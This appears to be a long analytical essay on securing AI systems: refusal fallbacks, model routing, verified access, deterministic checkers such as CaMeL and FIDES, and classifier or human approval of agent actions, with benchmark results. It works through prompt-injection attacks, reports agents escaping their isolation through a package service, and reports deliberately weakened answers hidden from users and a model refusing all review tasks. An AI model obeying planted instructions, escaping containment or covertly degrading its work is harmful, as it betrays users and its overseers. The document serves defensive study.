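Anthropic could use a fixed refusal as the fallback, printed by a few lines of code simple enough to verify. Aircraft designers lack this option because an aircraft in a dive still has to be flown. Anthropic already refuses requests to extract Claude's reasoning, and the API also returns a refusal if Opus is overloaded. Refusing every flagged request would remove {Opus, Opus's safeguards} from the count of what must be trusted, but it would also deny answers to the many harmless users whose requests set off the classifiers. The classifiers would still decide which requests to refuse, so this would do nothing about the requests they miss.

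### Routing to a more careful model

A router can also send a conversation to a model that the developer considers more careful. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, and OpenAI said such models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

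Suppose the policy is "no reply that encourages self-harm". For an unflagged message, the failure set is {router, ordinary model}, much as it is for Fable. For a flagged one, it is {reasoning model}. The two designs differ here because the reasoning model is at least as capable of writing a harmful reply as the model it replaces, so a capability test can't establish a limit on the harm. The owner has to trust the reasoning model's judgement, based on sample conversations and people's opinions about which replies were good.

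If the reasoning model is safer on sensitive subjects, the owner could let it answer every message and no longer have to trust the router. The router is there mainly because reasoning takes more time and computing power. Anthropic can't similarly send every request to Opus, because then nobody would be using Fable.

### Limits that users could not see

At first, one of Fable 5's safeguards neither sent requests to a fallback model nor notified the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Fable would still answer, but the limits would "not be visible to the user". Possible methods included changing the prompt, adding values to the model's activations to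 steer its behaviour, and training a small number of its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, but objected to the hidden limits. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card to state that flagged requests would fall back to Opus, as with the visible filters.

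*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. The claim about probing is plausible, since a notice tells someone trying to evade a classifier that the attempt has failed. But users who don't know they have set off a false alarm can't report it, so the claim about false alarms would have rested on Anthropic's own measurements.

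For users, the policy at stake was "when Fable answers, it does its best", and {Anthropic} was a failure set for it. A deliberately weakened answer could look just like an honest attempt at a hard question, and the only warning that answers might be weakened was a passage in a 319-page document.

Users still have to trust Anthropic to notify them whenever the system switches models. Unless Anthropic always does so, the absence of a notice doesn't show that the model is unchanged. The reversal did give the company a public commitment, and an employee or a careful tester might be able to show if it was broken.

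People who use Fable through another company's product also depend on that company to tell them which model answered. Bricken and colleagues explain that if a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, the API can start streaming Opus's answer without an event to mark the switch. The completed response includes a field naming the model that answered, but the application has to read it and show it to the user.

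### Checking who is asking

A scientist developing a vaccine and someone planning to make a weapon may need help with the same virus, and a classifier that sees only their requests may not be able to tell them apart. Verified-access programmes try to solve this by checking the person. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models for people doing defensive work, and the company plans to add Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. The other safeguards stay in place.

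For a verified scientist, much of the trust moves from the biology classifier to the identity check. Suppose the policy is "no malicious person gets expert help with a pathogen", and that the looser safeguards would let the request through. Then {vetting process} is a failure set, because it could admit a malicious applicant. {verified user} is another, because an honest scientist could later turn malicious, and {account security} is a third, because somebody could steal a login.

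Checks on an applicant's identity and job are easier to investigate than a classifier. An employer or a university can confirm where the applicant works, and clever wording in a request won't change the answer. But a confirmed identity and job are weak evidence of someone's intentions. The agency employee in Ross Anderson's example, who was selling cryptographic keys, had presumably passed much stricter vetting.

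One check may also cover many people. Under a separate plan that gives scientists cheaper access to Claude, Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its other researchers. If access to Mythos worked the same way, Anthropic would also be trusting the head to choose them well.

Records of what users do can reveal some mistakes in vetting. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days. It has since announced a system in which business customers store this data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Automated checks still look for misuse, but if a customer's employee were dishonest, following up an alarm would depend partly on that employee's colleagues.

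Even a basic fact about a user can be hard to check quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A programme that enrols organisations one at a time can check them more slowly and carefully, but reaches far fewer people. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

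## Fixed rules enforced outside the model

Classifiers, monitors, routers and identity checks all depend on a person or a trained model judging what a text means or what someone intends. When the guarded model is an agent, its owner can instead use ordinary code to check each request against a fixed rule, because an agent can't change anything in the world until other software carries out its request. The owner then treats the model as untrusted and requires only that the rule hold whatever the model proposes.

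### A payment the agent cannot make

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers under the policy "no payment to an unverified account, and none above £5,000". A clerk asks the agent to pay October's printing bill, but an attacker has altered the invoice. It now gives a different account number and claims, convincingly, that the printer has changed banks. This is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read in order to steer the agent. The injection works, and the agent decides to pay the new account.

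The agent can't send money itself. It can only fill in a form with fixed fields, in this case for a payment of £4,200 to account 40718822. The checker looks for the account on the company's list of verified accounts and compares the amount with the limit. The account isn't on the list, so the checker rejects the payment. It doesn't read the story about the change of bank, so a more convincing story wouldn't have changed the result.

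*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes the general form of this design. The model proposes an action from a finite list of types, each with typed fields, so an amount must be a number. A function with no AI in it returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns "allow", a separate piece of trusted code turns the proposal into an instruction to the bank.

The checker does well on the four measures. It is a few lines long, and its two yes-or-no tests give only four cases, so an engineer can try them all. The failure sets for the policy are {checker}, {list of verified accounts}, {payment software} and {the machine they run on}. The model is in none of these sets as long as it has no bank password. Much of the trust has moved to whoever can edit the list, and controlling that access is fairly ordinary for a company.

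The rule stops only what it describes. A dishonest printer with a verified account could still send a bill for £4,999, and the agent could pay the same bill twice. More rules would help with both problems. But for many actions, no list is enough. An assistant that answers e-mail has to write to new people every day, and whether a message is acceptable depends on where its contents and its address came from.

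### How CaMeL tracks where each value came from

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system built for cases like this. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the agent's work between two language models. Suppose the user asks, "Reply to my latest e-mail and say the meeting has moved to Friday." *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case.

One model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the latest e-mail, extracts the sender's address, and sends a specified subject and text to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When it fetches the e-mail, it stores the text in a variable that the planner never reads.

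Extracting the address requires understanding language, so the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which has no tools. An injection in the e-mail might make this model return the wrong address, but it can't do more, because the model's answer only fills in one value. The subject and the message came from the planner, and the program has no step for deleting files or forwarding the inbox.

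The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The extracted address stays marked as untrusted because it came from the e-mail. A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant reads one e-mail that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see both, so the assistant can't send Marco anything it writes from them without Alex's approval.

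Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy might let the assistant reply to an untrusted address but not send anything private to it.

The tags matter as much as the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines an agent that has the two models but no tags, and whose plan is to answer an e-mail using the user's private notes. An injection can make the tool-less model copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends. With tags, an answer is marked private if any of its inputs is private, and the interpreter refuses to send private answers. A computer-checked proof shows that in this example the notes stay secret whatever the tool-less model does. The seL4 proof gave the same kind of guarantee about programs that could do anything. Refusals can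 still leak information. Anyone who sees the refused requests in full learns about the notes, but seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

CaMeL protects the planner from being misled by data, but a hostile planner with aims of its own could still write a harmful program from an innocent request. Only CaMeL's policies could then block it. An owner who completely distrusts the model can therefore count only the policies, not the plans, as protection.

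### What it costs in usefulness

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office tasks. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL on it with GPT-4.1 and 629 attempted injections. Without protection, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 82.7% of its tasks when not under attack. With CaMeL, 0.2% of the attacks succeeded (about one), but the agent completed only 38.0% of its tasks. That 38.0% may be too low, because *Kairos* proposes a rival system and its test had nobody to approve the actions that CaMeL blocked.

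A more recent test found a smaller loss in performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran teams of agents on a set of professional tasks, and CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The test used no security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning in advance. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Models that are better at programming handle this better, so the loss may keep shrinking. It probably won't disappear, since some tasks can't be planned until the agent has looked around. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of a test with 60 open-ended tasks for that reason.

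Microsoft's FIDES relaxes the requirement to plan everything first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that chooses one step at a time, while FIDES labels everything the planner has read and hides untrusted text behind variable names. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three e-mails contains a meeting request. The planner has a model without tools answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the model without tools extracts the details, which go into the calendar without the planner seeing them. An attacker can fit almost no instructions into a yes or no, but can still cause or prevent the entry.

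With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced that to 21 by hiding the text, with its policy checks switched off, and to none with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
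| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same checks rose from 8 to 16 points when Costa and colleagues used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

Results from 2026 suggest that coarse rules cause much of the drop in completed tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a new run of the FIDES policy, which forbids consequential actions once anything untrusted is in the planner's context. It let 0.6% of attacks through, and the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks. A policy that applied to individual actions and arguments let 0.9% through, and the agent completed 62.5%. Part of the drop also comes from planners that don't take the policy into account. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such a planner may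 open an untrusted document it could have left hidden, and so lose permission for the next action it needs to take.

Fixed rules still prevent agents from completing many tasks when no person is there to grant exceptions. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line shell for agents that enforces rules on information flow. Without approvals, agents using the shell had a completion rate 35.3 percentage points lower on knowledge tasks than agents in a permissive sandbox, and 16.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

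*Kairos* recovers most of the loss by letting a second language model decide the cases that the rules leave open. This raised its agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 42.7% under strict rules alone to 85.1%. With the second model, 2.7% of attacks succeeded, which is within single-run noise of the rate under the strict rules. The second model can't override a rule that forbids an action, but authorization in the remaining cases depends on its judgement. In a test with a weaker agent and an attacker who adapted to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

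The best recent models also make the benchmarks less informative. In one of the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injections without a wrapper. The 95% interval for its true failure rate is 0 to 0.4%, the same as for GPT-5.5 with CaMeL, so this comparison doesn't support using CaMeL. The stronger reason to use it is the argument about the interpreter, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried. The test of GPT-5.5 alone covered only one set of attacks, which nobody had adapted to that model.

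### What still has to be trusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026 by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, gives the clearest list of what such a design leaves in the trusted computing base. The list includes the host operating system, the sandbox or other means of isolation, the policy, and the reference monitor that applies the policy. If the system tracks information, it also includes the labels and the software that passes them on and enforces them. A failure in any one of these is enough to defeat the protection. The model is outside the trusted computing base, and so are most tools, except those that do part of the enforcing. Because the model may attack the trusted computing base, every part it can reach has to withstand hostile requests, as an operating system must when it runs a malicious program.

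Other designs count differently.

| Source | Counted as trusted | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Operating system, isolation, policy, monitor, labels | None |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* | Parser, policy engine, labeller and flow checker, tool adapters, audit log | None |
| *Agent libOS* | Runtime managers, Python, storage, operating system, human approver and others | None |
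| *AgentKernel* | Identity registry, agent kernel, three adapters, Linux kernel filters, cryptography, classifiers | Two |

The five parts in the second row all run on an operating system, which the list leaves out. *Agent libOS* goes further than most by stating that if the owner turns on the graphical interface, the TCB also includes the whole interface and the outside software packages it uses.

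In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) keep language models and classifiers out of their TCB, but they concede that some policy decisions, such as whether data are sensitive, may depend on classifiers. They say the deterministic guarantee then covers what the system does with the classifier's verdict. That is true, but the classifier is still part of the TCB by the 1985 definition. If the system blocks a transfer only when a classifier labels the data sensitive, a wrong verdict breaks the policy.

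*AgentKernel* includes its two classifiers in the trusted computing base (TCB). One filters what reaches the agent, and the other helps decide which actions to permit. The paper acknowledges that the TCB is large, spans distributed services, kernel code and language models, and has not been minimised. It also acknowledges that nobody has established how well the classifiers withstand attack in this role. It suggests that the second classifier might be unnecessary if the ordinary checks and the Linux filters were expressive enough. So far, *AgentKernel* has neither machine-checked proofs nor published measurements of its security under attack.

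Labels are easy to get wrong. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it. One forgotten label can switch off the protection for whatever that tool returns, with no warning. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether that default would be workable.

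Labels can also get lost between agents. When each agent in a team runs CaMeL separately, one agent's output may become part of the next agent's instructions. Text that the first agent marked as untrusted then reaches the second agent's planner as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team is exposed if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded when the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels and kept the labels attached.

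### Is this kind of enforcement necessary and sufficient?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* claims that it is both, for what the paper calls authorization security, which means preventing actions that the user or the context does not permit. The claim doesn't extend to safety in general, since a user with permission to send e-mail can still send a harmful message.

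The argument that rules outside the model are necessary starts from the fact that a language model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream proves where a token came from. An attacker can imitate even the markers that introduce an official instruction, because they are tokens too. Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers dealt with by sending commands and data through separate channels. The paper presents as a theorem that an attacker always has some probability above zero of forging any separation that a model learns from content alone.

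The proof is only a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Its argument is that a learned rule is "forgeable by construction" because the attacker writes in the same medium that the rule examines. But a model that treated every word as data would be a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It would never obey a planted instruction, though it would be useless because it would ignore its user too. The argument does support a weaker claim, that nobody knows how to show that a useful model will always tell instructions from data, so an owner who needs a guarantee has to get it from somewhere else.

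Not every owner needs a fixed rule enforced outside the model. The paper's claim that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance" is right for a rule about what must never happen, when an attacker can keep trying. But a company that already accepts some losses from payment fraud might reasonably prefer a stated error rate of the kind Amer and colleagues recommend.

Sufficiency is easier to prove and tells us less. The theorem is that if the check is correctly built, contains no language model and sees every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that the policy denies. This is true, but it nearly restates its own conditions, and real systems fail because they don't meet those conditions. The theorem also doesn't establish that the policy denies the right things. If a fraudster had edited the payment checker's list of accounts, for example, the checker would still enforce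 that list correctly.

The paper proposes tests that such a system should pass, including no forbidden actions, false blocks below 5%, and a loss of less than 10% in task success. It reports no results. FIDES and CaMeL have met the first target or come very close. The limit on lost task success looks harder to meet, given that the strongest models lost 13.4 points under CaMeL with no policies in force.

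As far as anyone knows, a guarantee requires enforcement outside the model. That enforcement is enough only for the owner's wishes that somebody has written down as rules, and only if no action can avoid the check.

### Actions and meanings

Code can check a payment by comparing the account number with a list and the amount with a limit. But the chemistry assistant's only action is to show an answer, so a fixed rule would have to define a dangerous answer, which nobody can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about instructions such as "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on the context, and formal policy languages can't express it. *Kairos* makes no claims about harm caused by the agent's text alone. Fixed rules therefore can't replace Anthropic's classifiers, which judge text.

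The same gap appears inside actions that the rules allow. Costa and colleagues point out that an e-mail can trick the tool-less model into producing an empty summary. FIDES then sends the empty summary to the right person, with the right labels, and that person learns nothing about the e-mails. The owner could require every argument to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside e-mail. {tool-less model} is still a failure set for a policy that summaries are accurate. Similarly, a rule can confine a coding agent's files to one folder but can't detect a hidden flaw in the program the agent writes there.

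A checker's position also limits what it can detect. A checker that examines tool calls can detect a payment of £4,200 to a particular account, but it may miss a script that the agent writes and runs. A checker at the edge of the agent's virtual machine, like the one in *Kairos*, can inspect everything the script sends out, but only as files and network requests, so it can enforce fewer rules about an action's purpose. *AgentKernel* tries to do both by first checking the intended action, then having the Linux kernel restrict the tool's program to what that action needs.

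Even a rule about a named action can be wrong about what that action does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven real attacks on agents. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code let a harmless-looking network command run without approval, although the command could send data out.

### A boundary wider than the diagram

The condition that no action can avoid the check is probably the hardest to meet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, in July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past their isolation through a shared service that supplied software packages, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents' safeguards were switched off at the time. The service was part of the trusted computing base because it could reach the internet on the agents' behalf, but nobody had counted it as such.

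*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply known principles, not as evidence that isolation can't work. That seems fair, since checking every route out would have covered the package service. But people can say the same after any breach, and it doesn't help an owner find out beforehand whether the list of routes is complete. A modern company has many shared services, most of them set up by people who weren't thinking about hostile agents.

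The parts on the list can fail too. "Host operating system" can stand for tens of millions of lines of code, and a twenty-line payment checker is no safer than the machine it runs on. *Kairos* reduces this risk by running the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so the agent can't attack the host's kernel directly. But the virtual-machine software, the proxy that decrypts network traffic, the file-sharing layer and the host must still be trusted, and each is far larger than the rules it helps enforce.

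## Who writes the rules and grants exceptions

A fixed checker enforces whatever policy it receives, even a wrong one. The payment checker needed two short rules and a list of accounts, which a company can write once and keep. Most requests to an agent need their own rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* uses two small requests to show how hard those rules are to supply.

### Two requests about issue 745

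A programmer asks a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where teams store code and discuss problems with it, called issues. The agent needs permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but no other access to GitLab or the programmer's browser session. The programmer then types "summarize issue 745 for me". Now the agent has to read the issue and its comments but no longer needs to write anything. If it keeps the permission to comment, an instruction that a stranger planted in the discussion could lead it to post under the programmer's name.

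Google defines a set of permissions for Android apps, the developer of each app chooses the ones it needs in advance, and an analyst can read the app's code to check whether it really needs them. This works because an app does the same few things every day. An agent works out a new series of actions for each request, so no developer can specify the permissions it needs before the user types the request. A company could write a broader rule beforehand, such as "the agent may comment on any issue", but the agent would then hold permissions on thousands of issues unrelated to the task.

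By the time of the second request, the agent has read the page for issue 745, and outsiders may have written parts of it. If a model works out the new permissions with that page in its context, those outsiders can influence what it permits. Clearing the context first is safe, but the agent then loses its record of what it has done. The agent may also find, halfway through, that issue 745 depends on another issue that a good summary should cover too. A policy limited to issue 745 would stop the agent from reading the other issue, while a policy that allows it to follow links would let anyone who can edit issue 745 choose what the agent reads next.

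### Turning a request into rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that software translate requests and written policies into formal rules, which a fixed checker then enforces. Its standard for a correct translation is mutual entailment, meaning that the request and the rules agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. For every action *a* and every reachable state *s*:

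the rules permit *a* in *s* if and only if the request authorises *a* in *s*

Rules are too loose if they permit an action that the request doesn't authorise, and too tight if they block one that it does. Software can easily work out what the rules permit, but nobody has a procedure for working out what the request authorises, because ordinary sentences leave so much open. The programmer who asked for a comment "that we're done" may or may not have also wanted the agent to close the issue or notify everyone who had worked on it.

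An automatic test of whether the rules match a request also has to interpret the request, and will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose a model writes wrong rules for 50 requests out of 1,000, and a second model catches 40 of them. The checker that enforces the rules will then apply the other ten wrong policies exactly as written. The two models will probably misread some requests in the same way, since both read the same ambiguous sentences.

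Restricting how people phrase requests, or which kinds of rules the translator may write, can make the test more reliable. Somebody also has to define the terms the rules use, for example by listing which websites count as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats both as unsolved, along with the harder task of proving a limit on how far the rules can stray from the request. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also calls the problem open. It cites a system built on rules from policy documents that reached 90.1% recall, so it missed about one rule in ten.

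### When a language model writes the policy

In current systems a language model does the translating, which puts a model back into the trusted computing base. If the owner assumes the agent is hostile, {policy writer} is a failure set, because rules that are too loose let the agent do harm even if the checker works perfectly. Like CaMeL's planner, the policy writer can finish before the system fetches any web pages or e-mails, so instructions planted in them can't reach it, but it can still make mistakes.

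*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes by presenting several defences with tool calls that a task didn't need and counting how many they would have allowed. In one task from the AgentDojo benchmark, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent, which is standing payment 7, from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker wants the agent to use the same tool to redirect payment 6, so a policy that only lists permitted tools has to allow both changes or neither.

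The researchers also tried three wrong values for the new rent. Progent and AC4A, which have a model write a policy for each task, allowed the correct amount and all three wrong ones when that model was Claude Sonnet 5. AC4A's model could hardly have singled out the correct amount, because it writes the policy before the agent opens the notice, the only place the new rent appears.

The table gives results for all 97 tasks, again with Claude Sonnet 5. The first column of figures weights each unneeded call by the harm it could do, so an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as a look at the user's own data.

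| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 100% |
| AC4A, policy written once per task | 11.1% | 72% |
| Progent, policy updated during the task | 10.3% | 90% |
| CaMeL, program written in advance | 9.0% | 70% |
| Permission Assistant, a model judging each call | 8.1% | 96% |
| Exact rules taken from the benchmark's answers | 0.2% | 91% |

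The margins of error for the four real defences overlap, so the first column can't be used to rank them. It also provides no evidence that having a model write rules in advance allows fewer unneeded calls than having a model judge each call. The results also vary from run to run. In three runs on identical input, AC4A allowed between 9.6% and 13.6% of the unneeded calls. The benchmark itself confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules about what a task needs.

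Progent allowed 10.3% of the unneeded calls when its model updated the policy as results came in, and 16.1% when the first policy was frozen. But updating requires the model that writes the policy to read those results, and an attacker may have written some of them.

A written policy still has advantages over a model's unrecorded judgement. The programmer can read the rules for issue 745 before the agent acts. An engineer can use software to check that no rule permits writing to any other issue, and this check covers every possible action instead of a sample. Removing a permission never allows an action that the old rules forbade, provided the checker stays the same. A developer who retrains a model to refuse one more thing has no such assurance about the rest of its behaviour. If a person does read the rules, the failure set grows from {policy writer} to {policy writer, reader}.

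### Labels that spread to everything

Rules about information flow avoid some of this work, because one rule, such as "nothing private goes to outsiders", can cover many tasks. But whatever a language model writes inherits the restrictions on everything the model has read, because nobody can yet reliably tell which source influenced a given sentence.

Suppose an assistant reads a public web page, a salary file restricted to the personnel department, and a contract restricted to the sales team. There may then be nobody allowed to read what it writes next, even if it only copies a sentence from the web page. In what security researchers call label explosion, every text may carry every label by the end of a morning's work, and the rules then forbid nearly everything worth doing.

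*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much each source contributed, for example by removing the salary file and checking whether the assistant's output changes. That might work well on average, but it replaces a definite label with an estimate, and a wrong estimate could expose somebody's salary.

The established remedy is to grant exceptions. Declassification allows a specified release of sensitive information. For example, the personnel department might let the sales team see the average salary but not individual salaries. Endorsement allows untrusted data to be treated as trusted for a stated purpose, such as when the programmer lets the agent follow the installation instructions on a particular website. A digital signature on those instructions would prove who published them, but not that they are safe to follow.

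When the labels forbid almost everything, what the agent can do depends on the exceptions. Whoever grants them is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even if the labels and the checker are flawless. Systems often leave this decision to the user, who presumably knows best what the request meant.

### People who approve without reading

A user who approves actions can make errors, like any other component. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and later put the figure at 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the actions were probably harmless.

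A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

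Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even so, an owner who relies on human approval would need a reason to think real users do several times better than these testers. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips the approval prompts.

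People seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to read. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, and the company doesn't report whether users notice a dangerous step in a plan. But the contrast is a reason to ask people to approve one readable plan or policy per task instead of dozens of separate commands.

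### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. The software first checks each proposed action against the user's rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. If no rule applies, the software approves read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project folder. A separate Claude model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests.

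The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is "block", it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into allowing an action, and instructions planted in those pages or files can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may also lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't see the earlier search result showing whose job that was.

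When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Two groups of outside researchers have tested auto mode on requests that are deliberately vague about how far the agent may go, and their results look very different from Anthropic's. The papers are *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

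| Test of the classifier | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 ordinary actions | not applicable | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | not applicable |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 54% | 37% |

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but adds misses, as it does in Anthropic's two-stage filter for dangerous answers.

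In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier had to judge what a short sentence authorises, which is also where automatic translation fails.

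### What the user left out

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't state that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved it.

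The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which owner's files, which project and which environment the agent could touch. They submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

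Claude Code's misses come from only 24 actions, but the improvement appears in all three products. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. Using a stronger model as the checker helped much less. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code, and they fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to carry out any second-stage reviews and the software treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on 224 legitimate actions in a separate set of tasks rose from 23 to 134.

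The extra sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write them, and nobody has tested what happens if they get one partly wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the checkers can apply a clear rule most of the time, but it doesn't show where clear rules will come from.

A clear rule doesn't settle every case either. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. Users can also authorise a command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked the agent to run a particular deployment tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool deployed the project but also overwrote its source code. An approver that first saw a report of what the command did in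 a sandbox had enough evidence to block it.

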